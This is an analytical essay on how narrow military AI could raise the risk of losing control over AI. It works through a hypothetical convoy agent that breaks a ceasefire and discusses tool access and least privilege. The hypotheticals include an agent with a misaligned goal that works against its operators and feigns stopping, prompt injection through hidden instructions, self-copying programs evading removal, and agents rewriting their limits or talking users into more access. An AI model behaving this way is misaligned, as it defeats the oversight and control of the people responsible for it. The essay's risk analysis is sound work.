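The route through deployment starts with the disadvantage of delay. Kempkey and colleagues use "deployment" to mean building AI into critical and widely connected systems such as military command, logistics and intelligence. In a long war, each month spent testing a new system is a month without it. If making a system safer also makes it slower or less capable, a side that fears defeat has a reason to accept the less safe version. This reason would mostly disappear if developers could align a system without making it much slower or less capable.

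A second route is through affordances, the resources and opportunities an AI system has to act on the world. A long war weakens a government's ability to supervise important decisions, and a government short of officials and officers might give some of their work to AI. A misaligned system in such a role would learn more about its surroundings and have more power. It could also act without approval, so warning signs might go unnoticed for longer. Kempkey and colleagues think this is most plausible in fragile states after prolonged fighting. They add that the effect could be small, or even reversed, if AI helped officials do their jobs instead of replacing them, for example by improving records and reducing corruption.

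War could also make a failure harder to detect and stop. Outsiders may have little reliable information from a war zone, and if they do see something wrong, they may not be able to tell whether an AI system caused it. Even if they can, there may be nobody with the undisputed authority, physical access and security needed to inspect the system or shut it down. AI systems on different sides might also interact and fail in ways that testing each system alone would not reveal. Satellite images and other public information could make wars easier to observe, so the researchers suggest the inability to step in may be the larger concern.

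They did not quantify any of this. For two other dangers, escalation to a great-power war and catastrophic terrorism, they built models that multiply several terms, much like the product above, and rated most of the terms in words such as "unlikely" and "highly likely". They judged the mechanisms for loss of control too speculative for even such a rough model, which would have given false precision. They call the link a priority for further work, not a settled finding. This is a good reason to treat the doubling in the example of X and Y as an illustration of the arithmetic, not an estimate.

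Kempkey and colleagues also give the counterargument that commanders at war may prefer reliable systems to powerful but unpredictable ones, because a failure in battle can be disastrous for them. In the example, suppose Y's commanders respond to the crisis by testing the agent for longer, so that D falls from 10 to 8 per cent, while A and F still rise as before. The risk would be 0.08 × 0.24 × 0.60, or about 1.15 per cent. This is much lower than 2.16 per cent but still slightly above the starting level, so caution about what to deploy would not necessarily make up for wider access and weaker supervision.

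The Patriot shootdowns support both sides of this argument. Commanders cared about reliability, and they barred crews from using the launchers' fully automatic mode after the loss of the F/A-18. But the Army had taken the system to war with a misclassification problem that its own tests had revealed. Commanders' preference for reliable weapons is of limited use if they learn about a fault only in combat.

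All three routes also assume that smaller states or armed groups can get AI capable enough to be dangerous in this way. They might get it through arms racing or by downloading powerful models that developers release publicly, but Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when.

The researchers' argument starts from a war rather than a narrow weapon, and it involves narrow AI mainly through its effect on what leaders believe. They argue that the visible use of AI in surveillance, targeting and logistics has already strengthened leaders' view that AI changes the balance of power. Autonomous weapons may also strengthen the belief that whoever moves first will win. A leader who believes both has a reason to deploy more general systems early, even if those beliefs are wrong. This is plausible, but showing how often it happens would require evidence about actual decisions.

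### Autonomous weapons as a precedent

Narrow AI weapons could also affect the risk of loss of control through the rules that states make, or fail to make, for them. In 2020, Aguirre described agreements on autonomous weapons as a rehearsal for governing general AI. Both problems involve racing, secrecy, national governments and systems that are hard to predict. As these systems improve, the danger shifts from malfunctions to what they can do when they work well.

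Aguirre argues that institutions able to govern general AI are unlikely to appear quickly or from nothing. Bodies that work on AI governance often leave out military questions so that their members can agree more easily, but those questions would matter most in a race between states. Regulating autonomous weapons would give governments practice in handling them. Aguirre also thinks this is the easiest place to start, since most AI researchers oppose an arms race in such weapons and few members of the public support the weapons. If he is right, an agreement on autonomous weapons would lower D by making a later race less likely, and a failure to agree would leave each state expecting the others to race.

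Some readers of his post were not convinced. One thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful general AI would come out of work on science and engineering or on commercial services, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong model. Aguirre accepted that agreements on weapons would then matter less, but he wanted to prepare for several possibilities. Later developments support that reader's view. Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies are driving AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Negotiating a treaty among defence ministries would be poor preparation for regulating private companies.

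The same reader doubted that an agreement would achieve much even for weapons, because a rule that a human must approve each attack changes little if that person presses "confirm" every time without understanding the decision. The reader added that such an agreement might use up the willingness of governments and companies to accept global rules. Another reader worried that campaigners who pushed for bad rules on weapons would lose the trust they needed to get good rules on general AI. Aguirre replied that goodwill is probably not in fixed supply and that one agreement tends to make the next easier. He cited the Biological Weapons Convention, which he said made the world more stable and left the biotechnology industry healthy. Neither side had much evidence about how one arms agreement affects the next, so both relied on their general views of regulation.

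A treaty's usefulness as a precedent depends partly on whether anyone can check that states are keeping it. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent test, because methods for reading a neural network's inner workings are not yet good enough to settle an argument between experts.

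This difficulty partly supports Aguirre's comparison. A drone that waits for permission to fire and one that does not may have the same hardware, so inspectors would face some of the problems they would later face with general AI. Methods that worked for drones might carry over, but if inspectors found none, the precedent would be a treaty that nobody could enforce. Fujimoto and Benz allow that it may be too early for formal limits on AI and describe confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military research, as an alternative. Arms control has also weakened since Aguirre wrote. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

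### Persuasion tools and the ability to notice danger

An influence system might raise F by making a society worse at recognising dangerous AI systems. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Persuasion Tools* that such tools could become powerful well before general AI exists. His examples include software that finds which messages work on which people, recommendation systems that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation.

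Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect these tools to improve faster than people's defences. Language models were progressing quickly and had made it cheap to measure subtle things such as a person's ideology. Software could also learn constantly from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists relied on slow and unclear signs of success. He expected ideological movements to use the tools to win and keep followers. People would then find it harder to agree on what was true, and society would become worse at solving problems, including problems with AI. In terms of the product, people might still be arguing about whether an agent was dangerous when the time to stop it ran out. D could also rise if the same arguments blocked rules on testing.

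Kokotajlo labelled the essay as speculation. He expected a gradual decline in collective reasoning, not a massive one, and gave only a 5 per cent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. His subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", was bolder. A reader objected that the essay described something that makes a catastrophe more likely, or that concentrates power among humans, rather than a takeover by AI. Kokotajlo replied that the subtitle had been a mistake, although he still thought that an ideology which conquered the world with such tools could count as an unusual kind of AI takeover. Most of his argument does not depend on that case, only on the claim that better persuasion tools make people worse at dealing with AI.

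In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report a field experiment that tested one way this might happen. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

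Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments using open conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have one.

This counts against the idea that a chatbot could quietly change a population's views. The reason the effect was so small is less clear. Covert argument may be a weak way to persuade people, or the policy may have come up too rarely for the chatbot to say much about it. In the second case, a more aggressive system could persuade more people, but users might notice.

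People who do have an open conversation can change their views a lot. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of such conversations remained after a month. If the same share of the 21 points lasted, about 8 or 9 points would remain.

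But an influence operation has to find people who are willing to talk. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign for the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7 per cent of voters messaged by a chatbot replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the full 21 points, the average shift across all the voters contacted would have been about 0.36 points. That is less than the 1 point from covert persuasion, which reached people through a chatbot they were already using. A state that controlled a popular chatbot might therefore achieve more by covert means, despite the much weaker effect on each person. One point could decide a close vote, although rival operations pushing in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

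Real influence operations have had little visible effect. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and that some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. He also found no sign of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since many other things affect votes. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, likewise thinks that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory, but warns that this ability is unusually hard to measure.

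These findings mostly concern messages and conversations. Kokotajlo was more worried about systems that select what people read, and Tadepalli deliberately left the manipulation of recommendation systems out of his survey. A recommendation system can work without anyone agreeing to a conversation, so low reply rates don't suggest it would fail.

Kokotajlo also considered the possibility that truth would win if every side had equally good tools, but he thought it improbable. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could move belief substantially in either direction, with no consistent advantage for the truth. But later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and instructing the models to give only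 accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that people who have been misled can recover if someone corrects them, but correction is less likely where a state controls the information they receive.

None of these experiments measured whether people become slower to notice and act on a danger, which is what Kokotajlo's argument is about. A propaganda campaign could have that effect without changing many opinions, for example if people stopped trusting true warnings along with false ones. On the present evidence, this route to loss of control is plausible but probably weak.

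### Whether any military advantage would do the same

Some of these pressures have little to do with AI. Y might also have hurried its agent into service because it feared quieter submarines or faster missiles, and any war can shorten testing or distract the people who should be watching for faults. A narrow AI system adds a reason to respond with more AI. If a new missile had frightened Y just as much, Y might have spent more of its money on missile defences and extra launchers. If D had then risen to 12 per cent instead of 15, with A and F rising as before, the risk would have been about 1.73 per cent. Only 0.43 of the 1.16-point rise would therefore be due to the rival's weapon being an AI system, and the rest would be due to fear in general.

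The argument from precedent is more specific to AI, because a treaty on missiles would give governments little practice in inspecting software. But it depends on which rules states agree on, and it would apply even if no state had a lead. The argument from persuasion does not require a military, since a political party or an advertiser could do the same damage. Kokotajlo himself mentions suggestions that the printing press helped to cause religious wars and that radio helped totalitarian movements.

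The argument also requires military pressure to speed up deployment more than commercial competition in AI already does. Kempkey and colleagues are unsure whether smaller wars would do this. If a company would have released the same agent six months later anyway, the military race has mainly removed six months of testing. How much that matters depends on whether the testing would have found the misalignment.

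## The case that narrow systems become dangerous as tools of general agents

State X's recogniser was not connected to state Y's agent and raised the risk only by worrying Y's leaders. The danger would be more direct if a general agent could operate the narrow system. The agent would do the planning that a jammer or a targeting model cannot do, and would gain skills it lacks. In the product D × A × F, such a connection mainly raises A, the chance that a misaligned agent gets decisive access.

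### How an agent uses a tool

A language model by itself only produces text. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, being able to describe an action does not give a model the ability to perform it. Tool access supplies that ability. Software around the model turns some of its text into commands for other programs and returns their results. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for tool access that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, shows how this works:

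1. The software requests a list of tools from each connected program. Every entry has a name and a definition of the inputs the tool accepts, and most have a short description.
2. The model reads the list along with its task, chooses a tool and writes a command containing the tool's name and the input values.
3. The software sends the command to the program, which checks it and either carries it out or returns an error.
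4. The model reads the result, revises its plan and chooses again, until it judges that the task is complete.

The model can use error messages to correct its requests. If it requests an image with the date in the wrong format, the program can return an explanation, and the model can fix the date and try again. An engineer therefore doesn't have to retrain the agent for each new tool. A clear description of the tool is often enough, so connecting a narrow system to a general agent can take little time and effort.

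The list can vary with the authorisation the software presents, so an agent working for a supply clerk might see only a map search. The protocol requires connected programs to check inputs, control access and limit how fast commands arrive. But it only recommends that a person be able to refuse a command, so a developer can follow the standard and still let every command run without human approval.

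*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes tools that add to a model's knowledge from tools that let it change its surroundings. A targeting model that an agent queries is the first kind, and a jammer that it commands is the second. The difference matters less in a headquarters, where an officer may act on the answer to a query within seconds.

### Three permitted commands and a broken ceasefire

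Suppose that two armies have agreed a ceasefire, and a headquarters gives a general agent the job of protecting a supply convoy overnight. The agent has three tools:

- A targeting model takes an area and returns a list of vehicles with scores. The agent may search anywhere in the sector.
- A jammer takes a frequency band, an area and a duration. The agent may use it for up to 20 minutes at a time.
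- A messaging system reaches every friendly unit. The agent may send warnings, but it may not order anyone to fire.

The agent searches the road ahead and finds six vehicles near a bridge, which the targeting model scores at 0.84 for "armoured vehicle". The agent warns a nearby artillery battery about them, then jams the band they are transmitting on so that they cannot direct an attack on the convoy.

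The battery uses the same band to talk to headquarters. The army wrote its standing orders years before it had any AI, and they allow a unit that has lost contact with its commanders to fire on a reported threat. The battery tries to confirm the warning, gets no answer and fires. The vehicles belonged to the other army, which was only changing the guard at a checkpoint, and the attack ends the ceasefire.

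| | Battery can reach headquarters | Battery has lost contact |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Nothing happens | The battery waits, because it has no reported target |
| Warning | Headquarters tells it to hold fire | The battery fires |

Every command was within the agent's permissions, and nobody had approved an attack. An officer who had to confirm each command might well have allowed the search, the warning and the 20 minutes of jamming, since all three are routine requests. To see the danger, the officer would have needed to know the agent's whole plan, as well as the battery's radio band and standing orders.

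Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof that this can happen. The method starts with a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each stating that certain capabilities together produce another. Whenever every condition of a rule is present, its result joins the set, and the process repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is called the closure, written cl. Let w be a warned battery, c a battery cut off from headquarters and f an attack, with one rule: w and c together produce f. Then:

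cl({w}) = {w}

cl({c}) = {c}

cl({w, c}) = {w, c, f}

Neither the jamming nor the messages lead to an attack alone, but together they do, even if one agent controls the jammer and another sends the messages. Each part would pass a safety test on its own, so testing them separately would miss the attack.

The mathematics is simple. Spera acknowledges that security engineers have known for decades that harmless privileges can combine into harmful ones. The paper adds a way to calculate quickly what a given set of tools can reach. It reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 multi-tool sequences from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Most such steps are harmless, such as booking a flight after checking both the price and the visa rules, so the figure shows that combinations are common but not how many are dangerous.

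The calculation also depends on a complete list of rules. In the convoy example, the crucial rule was in the battery's standing orders, so engineers who mapped only the agent's software would have missed it. Compiling that list seems a bigger obstacle for armies than the mathematics, because much of what happens after a message arrives depends on people, training and old paperwork.

### A misread order, false data or a misaligned goal

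The same three commands could have very different causes, and the log might look identical in each case.

The agent may have misread its orders. Perhaps an officer typed "keep the bridge clear" to stop the convoy from parking on it, and the agent thought it should keep everyone else away. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 leading models took an unauthorised action in 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous tasks, against an average of 8.4 per cent on tasks with other kinds of trap. The researchers deliberately built traps into the tasks, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. In the report's terms, a misread order is an accident, because the agent is still trying to do what it thinks its operators want.

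An enemy who wanted the ceasefire to fail could instead have altered the targeting model's scores, or hidden a sentence in a document so that the agent would read it as an instruction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes this danger to delegated authority. The attacker isn't permitted to use the jammer, but the agent is, and the attacker can trick it into doing so. The survey recommends treating everything a tool returns as untrusted and restricting commands to fixed formats. An attacker could still enter a false number in a field that accepts only numbers, but not a hidden instruction.

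Supplying false data is a form of misuse by the attacker. If an attacker used hidden instructions to take over the agent completely, its operators would lose control of it, but to another person. That fits the older defence usage of "loss of control", in which an adversary gains control of a weapon.

If its goal is misaligned, the agent itself works against its operators. Suppose its developers trained it by rewarding on-time convoys, and it learned to remove anything that might delay them. It knows that headquarters would refuse an attack, so it chooses the radio band *because* the battery will lose contact. Only this case is misaligned loss of control. Even here, a single attack would count only under the broader definitions, unless people could not stop the agent or the damage grew.

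If an officer stepped in, an agent that had misread its orders or believed false data would have no reason to continue once it had the correct information. A misaligned agent might agree to stop and then look for other permitted commands with the same effect. Investigators could also replay the night in a simulator and offer the agent a second band that would silence the vehicles without cutting off the battery. If the agent kept choosing the band that cut off the battery, this would be some evidence of a misaligned goal, although an agent that recognised the simulation might behave differently.

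Stix and colleagues think loss of control could result from "pure malfunctions" as well as from misaligned goals. In a pure malfunction, a system stops working as intended without being misaligned. Their example is a rare string of characters that unexpectedly made an early language model explain the word "distribute". A similar fault in an agent with access to weapons could do great damage, and solving alignment would not prevent such faults.

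### One planner over many cyber tools

Dubber and Lazar expect military cyber agents to follow this pattern. The agents they describe consist of modules, some of them specialised AI models and others ordinary software, each tuned for one kind of work such as gathering information or writing code. An "operations module" assigns tasks to the others, reads their results and revises the plan. The specialised modules would have no more strategic awareness than a target recogniser, but a general model in the planning role could supply it.

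In 2025, they thought planning was the weakest part of the design. Programs had done well in hacking contests with clear rules, but real networks are much messier, and a reliable operations module was still only a possibility. They thought steady progress on longer tasks would probably change this. Leading agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the objection is weaker. Joining the modules reliably is still a separate problem, but it requires far less than building a superintelligence.

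Dubber and Lazar also suggest that a state might deliberately hand over control to a cyber agent that acts as a "dead hand", retaliating automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders or cuts them off. This might appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. But a system built to act without leaders' orders would be hard to recall after a false alarm. Dubber and Lazar also expect competition to push states to deploy such agents before fully testing them.

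Dubber and Lazar think a program on a single computer is as fragile as a single drone, since its owners can disconnect the machine. The decisive difference is copying, because the remaining copies can replace those that defenders remove. A simple model shows the effect. Let N be the number of copies, g the number of new copies each one makes in a day and r the share that defenders then remove:

N(tomorrow) = N(today) × (1 + g) × (1 − r)

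A program that copies itself can replace its own losses, whereas a fleet of 1,000 drones cut to 50 stays at 50 until a factory builds more. If defenders delete 950 of 1,000 copies and then stop, the remaining 50 can double each day and pass 1,000 again on the fifth day. To shrink the total at that rate of growth, defenders would have to remove more than half of the copies every day.

In practice, growth would stop when the program ran out of vulnerable computers, and a large AI model needs more powerful machines than most networks have. Defenders can also lower g. If a security update cuts it to 0.25, they need to remove only a little more than 20 per cent of the copies a day. Self-spreading programs without any AI have the same advantage over drones, so copying alone does not explain why an agent would be worse. The planner would add the ability to find a new way to spread after the update,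 which would raise g again.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Stix and colleagues suggest controlling an agent's access without waiting for a full understanding of its abilities. Researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI system cause loss of control, and at what level. People deploying a system can decide today what it connects to. The framework has three parts:

- *Deployment context* is the combination of where people use a system and what they use it for. A military system that only transliterates archive documents carries much less risk than one that helps choose targets.
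- *Affordances* here include an internet connection or a link to a jammer.
- *Permissions* determine which of these it may use and how. A system might be able to open a social-media site but have no permission to post there.

The researchers call a context "high-stakes" if a malfunction could have severe effects and would likely spread before anyone could respond, because of complexity and lack of time. For these and other uses, they mainly advise granting only the access that the task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. They would reject some uses, including direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the safeguards.

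The convoy agent had more access than it needed:

| Tool | What the agent could do | What might have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting model | Search the whole sector | Search the road and the land beside it |
| Jammer | Jam any band for 20 minutes | Jam only bands that no friendly unit uses |
| Messages | Warn any unit | Warn the convoy's escort |

Narrower access to either the jammer or the messages would have prevented the attack. But a careful officer could have decided that warning the artillery was part of protecting a convoy, and that the enemy's main radio band was the one most worth jamming. Least privilege works poorly if people apply it to each tool separately. Stix and colleagues also advise checking how failures could spread through connected systems, including those without AI, which might have uncovered the battery's standing orders.

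They expect these limits to weaken over time. Restricting an agent makes it less useful, so commercial and military competition will encourage people to loosen the restrictions. More capable systems might also persuade their users to grant more access, or find ways around the limits. Society could then reach what the researchers call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They think it highly likely that something eventually will.

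That last step depends on the annual chance of a serious enough malfunction, which they do not give. If it were 1 per cent, the chance of at least one such malfunction in a century would be about 63 per cent. If it were 0.01 per cent, the chance would be about 1 per cent. They show that nobody could rule out such a malfunction in advance, but how worried to be depends heavily on the rate.

### Whether combined services amount to an agent

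The convoy agent was a planner from the start. An army could try to avoid the problem by buying only narrow services and leaving the planning to its officers. An older dispute is about whether a collection of such services would remain narrow.

Holden Karnofsky distinguished between tool AI and agent AI. A tool calculates which action would score best and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries the action out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be useful in the safer tool form. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions), the writer Gwern disagreed for two reasons.

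One reason is speed. If a person's approval takes half of the time needed for a decision, then making the machine infinitely fast can only double the overall speed. With h as the person's share of the original time and s as the factor by which the machine's part speeds up:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person takes up half the time in a process and the machine does the other half ten times faster, the whole process is only 1.8 times as fast. The better the machine becomes, the more its users gain by removing the person, and in trading or war a slower competitor loses. People may also become worse at checking the machine once they rarely make decisions themselves. Gwern points to chess contests between teams that combined humans and computers, where human choices at first improved the computer's play and later became a source of mistakes.

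Gwern's other reason is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning. Suppose an engineer has a transmitter with 1,000 power settings and wants to find the lowest one that blinds a radar. A system that chooses its own tests can halve the remaining range each time, so it needs about 10 tests. A system that learns from randomly chosen settings might need about 1,000 tests to be equally precise. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became better than any human by playing against itself.

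This second argument is weaker than the first for military systems, because a system can gain much of the learning advantage while remaining narrow. The jammer described earlier, for example, already chooses its own tests but makes no plans outside the radio spectrum.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that a collection of AI services could match the abilities of a general agent without acting like one. Services can have separate tasks with no common objective. One might propose targets while another looks for reasons to reject them, and people could consult either. A service that works as a fixed function, always giving the same kind of output for the same input, cannot negotiate with the others or adjust its behaviour to help them. Drexler also expects efficiency to keep services narrow, because unused abilities waste computing power.

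Drexler accepts that speed will favour direct AI control in missile defence and other fast exchanges. But he argues that commanders have more time for strategy, and that an AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could just as well offer them several excellent options. They could also approve a fast response in advance, as the United States has done by planning its nuclear strategy over decades. Drexler therefore expects senior officials to keep strategic authority.

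The convoy example shows a weakness in this division between tactics and strategy. Protecting a convoy for one night is a tactical task, the kind both writers expect armies to automate, but it ended a ceasefire, which is a strategic outcome. Reserving strategic decisions for humans is of limited use if tactical systems can change the strategic situation before anyone decides.

Drexler accepts that collections of services can be unsafe. People could combine them into a full general agent, and interacting services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He sees no clear boundary between collections of services and general agents. He and Gwern therefore disagree mostly about what people will build, and much less about what is possible.

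Later developments mostly favour Gwern on this point. Drexler thought that a general agent would require conceptual breakthroughs, whereas ordinary engineering could produce services, but language models then combined a wide range of abilities in one system. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are now building agents because their customers want them. But Drexler was right that specialised parts would remain useful, since a general agent can use a targeting model more easily than it can learn to replace one.

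*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a way both writers could be partly right. General ability could emerge from a network of specialised agents that pass work to one another, even if no single agent has it. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol make this easier by reducing the work needed to connect agents. If connecting them still takes a lot of work, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to emerge. An army's decision to give all its narrow systems a common interface could therefore matter more than its decision to buy any one of them.

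### Whether the danger lies in the agent or the tool

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the danger comes from the agent. The targeting model did not malfunction in the convoy example, and a well-aligned agent could use it safely. On this view, narrow military AI contributes to loss of control only as a tool that a misaligned agent can use.

The objection is right about where a misaligned goal comes from. A better targeting model does not make an agent misaligned, and a jammer has no goals to pass on. But the tool affects how much harm a failure does, and how fast. A rough formula for the harm from one failure is:

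H = r × t × h

Here r is the number of harmful actions per minute, t is the number of minutes before people stop them, and h is the average harm from each action. Suppose an agent wrongly treats ambulances as military vehicles, and its operators need 20 minutes to notice. If the agent can only recommend targets to an officer, one every five minutes, it makes four bad recommendations, and the officer may reject some of them. If the same agent, with the same error, can direct a drone fleet at ten attacks a minute, it makes 200 attacks.

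A lead in narrow AI could raise all three terms. Faster drones raise r, and drones that hit their targets twice as often roughly double h. A misaligned agent could raise t by deliberately using a jammer to block the order to stop, as the badly designed jammer did by accident. More powerful tools would make even a perfectly aligned agent more dangerous, because it could still misread orders or act on false data.

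Narrow systems can also reduce the harm. A specialised recogniser may be better than a general agent at telling an ambulance from a troop carrier. A tool can also enforce limits regardless of the agent's goal. If the convoy's jammer had rejected every command to block a friendly band, the agent could not have used it to cut off the battery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an agent with read-only access to a database cannot change the data directly, although the agent's answers may still mislead people or reach other systems with wider permissions.

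These limits hold only while the agent cannot change them. An agent that could rewrite the jammer's software, or get the password of someone with wider access, would no longer be restricted to the permissions its operators had chosen. The reply to the sceptic also matters less if a general agent could do as much damage without any military tools.

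## The case that people can lose control with no agent involved

A headquarters that cannot find the enemy or reach its own units has lost control of a battle, even if every AI system involved is narrow and works exactly as its makers intended. On the fourth view, this is a real loss of control, and a misaligned general agent is only one of its possible causes. Chin and colleagues give the most detailed basis for this view. Their definition concerns whether people can still set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, while most others concern whether people can constrain an AI system.

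A party has control only if its goals are not a foregone conclusion and it has a reliable way to achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which has no reliable method of winning. The party that sets the goals may be a person, an army or humanity as a whole, and it pursues them through a system that can include people, machines and institutions. Chin and colleagues write control as a function f(g, s) of a goal g and a system s. Its value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it. An army can therefore have control over one goal, such as holding a bridge, but not over another, such as ending the war.

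On this account, people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. Enough disruption has the same effect.

### Four requirements and three narrow systems

Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control, and a party loses some control when any of them fails:

1. *Goal-setting.* The party can set goals and replace them when circumstances change.
2. *A control loop.* Its system senses the surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and then senses the result.
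3. *Capacity.* The system can cope with the disturbances it meets, which the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby called having "requisite variety". A missile defence that can shoot down any one missile may still fail against 1,000 at once.
4. *Aligned sub-goals.* What each part of the system tries to do supports the goals of the whole.

Capacity only helps if people use it. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours.

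Target recognition software can take over decisions from people. Some autonomous weapons identify a target, decide to attack and fire without any human involvement. Even when an officer approves each attack, the officer considers only the targets the software has listed, and nobody reviews the vehicles it left out.

Jamming breaks the loop by cutting off the reports headquarters uses to sense and the orders it uses to act. If reports arrive two hours late and an enemy column drives at 30 kilometres an hour, its position on the map may be wrong by 60 kilometres. Jamming can also misalign sub-goals, because units that lose contact fall back on their own standing orders, as the artillery battery did in the ceasefire example.

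Influence affects goal-setting and is the hardest of the three to judge, because people also change their goals for good reasons. Chin and colleagues consider control lost when someone's new lower-level goals no longer support the higher-level goals the person still holds, regardless of whether the goals are good. For example, a public that wants peace might come to support an ultimatum that makes war more likely.

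In a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change remained after they went back to a chronological feed. This evidence is useful because the chatbot experiments described earlier did not test systems that select what people read. But the experiment shows only that attitudes changed, and users may have been just as able to choose their own goals as before.

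### What the account implies about war

The most direct military example in Chin and colleagues is a weapon that kills someone, who can then no longer set goals. A strike that an AI system recommends against a country's leaders could also leave its government unable to set goals.

In another example, a government uses AI to monitor its border with a neighbour it distrusts, and the system begins to make too many errors. The government feels it has lost control of the border, so it sends a battle-ready force to guard it while engineers repair the system. The neighbour thinks the force is preparing to invade, and the two countries end up in a war that neither wanted. The original fault was small and fixable, but the government's attempt to regain full control led to war.

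In the terms used so far, this is an accident followed by escalation. Chin and colleagues would add that both governments lost control, because both wanted to avoid war and could not. They report no evidence yet that AI has driven humanity towards war, although they mention reports of autonomous weapons in Libya and Ukraine. More broadly, they worry that AI not only expands what armies can do, as earlier weapons did, but also affects what armies decide to do.

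### Delegating until nobody can check

Passive loss of control begins when people delegate important decisions because they trust an AI system or fear falling behind a competitor. The decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies on loss of control but excluded the passive kind because they focused on AI systems that resist oversight. Their review therefore provides little evidence about how likely passive loss of control is.

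The clearest military example is targeting, where an officer can approve every decision without really making it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect loss of control, cites documented cases from an active conflict in which officers approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as 20 seconds. The officers mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic and did not examine or understand how the system had made its classification.

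Suppose a recogniser lists 300 targets a day. At 20 seconds each, one officer can approve them all in 100 minutes. If a proper check against other intelligence took 30 minutes per target, the list would take 150 hours, or about 19 officers on eight-hour shifts. An army with three such officers could check only 48 targets. It would have to find more staff, ignore the other 252 targets or approve them with barely a look. Of the four requirements, the reviewers lack capacity. A recogniser that finds more targets makes this shortage worse, even if its error rate falls.

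People under pressure may also stop looking for errors. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions and disregard information that contradicts them. It argues that heavy workloads, time pressure and high stakes make this much worse. The paper is about language models that advise commanders, but an officer approving targets works under similar conditions.

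Officers may also make the opposite mistake and distrust a system that is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US Military Academy cadets with members of the public of similar age and education, notes that little behavioural research exists on automation bias in military settings. The 20-second approvals show that this bias can occur, but not how common it is.

Commanders can correct hasty approval fairly easily by ordering officers to slow down, but lost skills are harder to recover. Chin and colleagues report an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. In another study, doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths.

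Neither study involved soldiers, and the fractions experiment does not show that the effect lasts. But if an army's analysts had not searched images for targets themselves in ten years, few might be able to tell when the recogniser was wrong. The army could still switch the recogniser off, but it would then have no good way to find targets, so its commanders might reasonably leave a faulty system running.

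Competition could lead careful people into this position, which makes it a structural risk. Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, describes scenarios in which people gradually hand over control to increasingly advanced systems to stay economically and militarily competitive. Fujimoto and Benz think a military leader who refused to adopt a superior system might even appear irresponsible. They suggest that countries could insist that their *adversaries* keep humans in control. If both sides complied, neither would have to automate just to match the other's speed. But each country would need a way to know that the other's officers were making decisions rather than just pressing a button.

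### Armies that no longer need people

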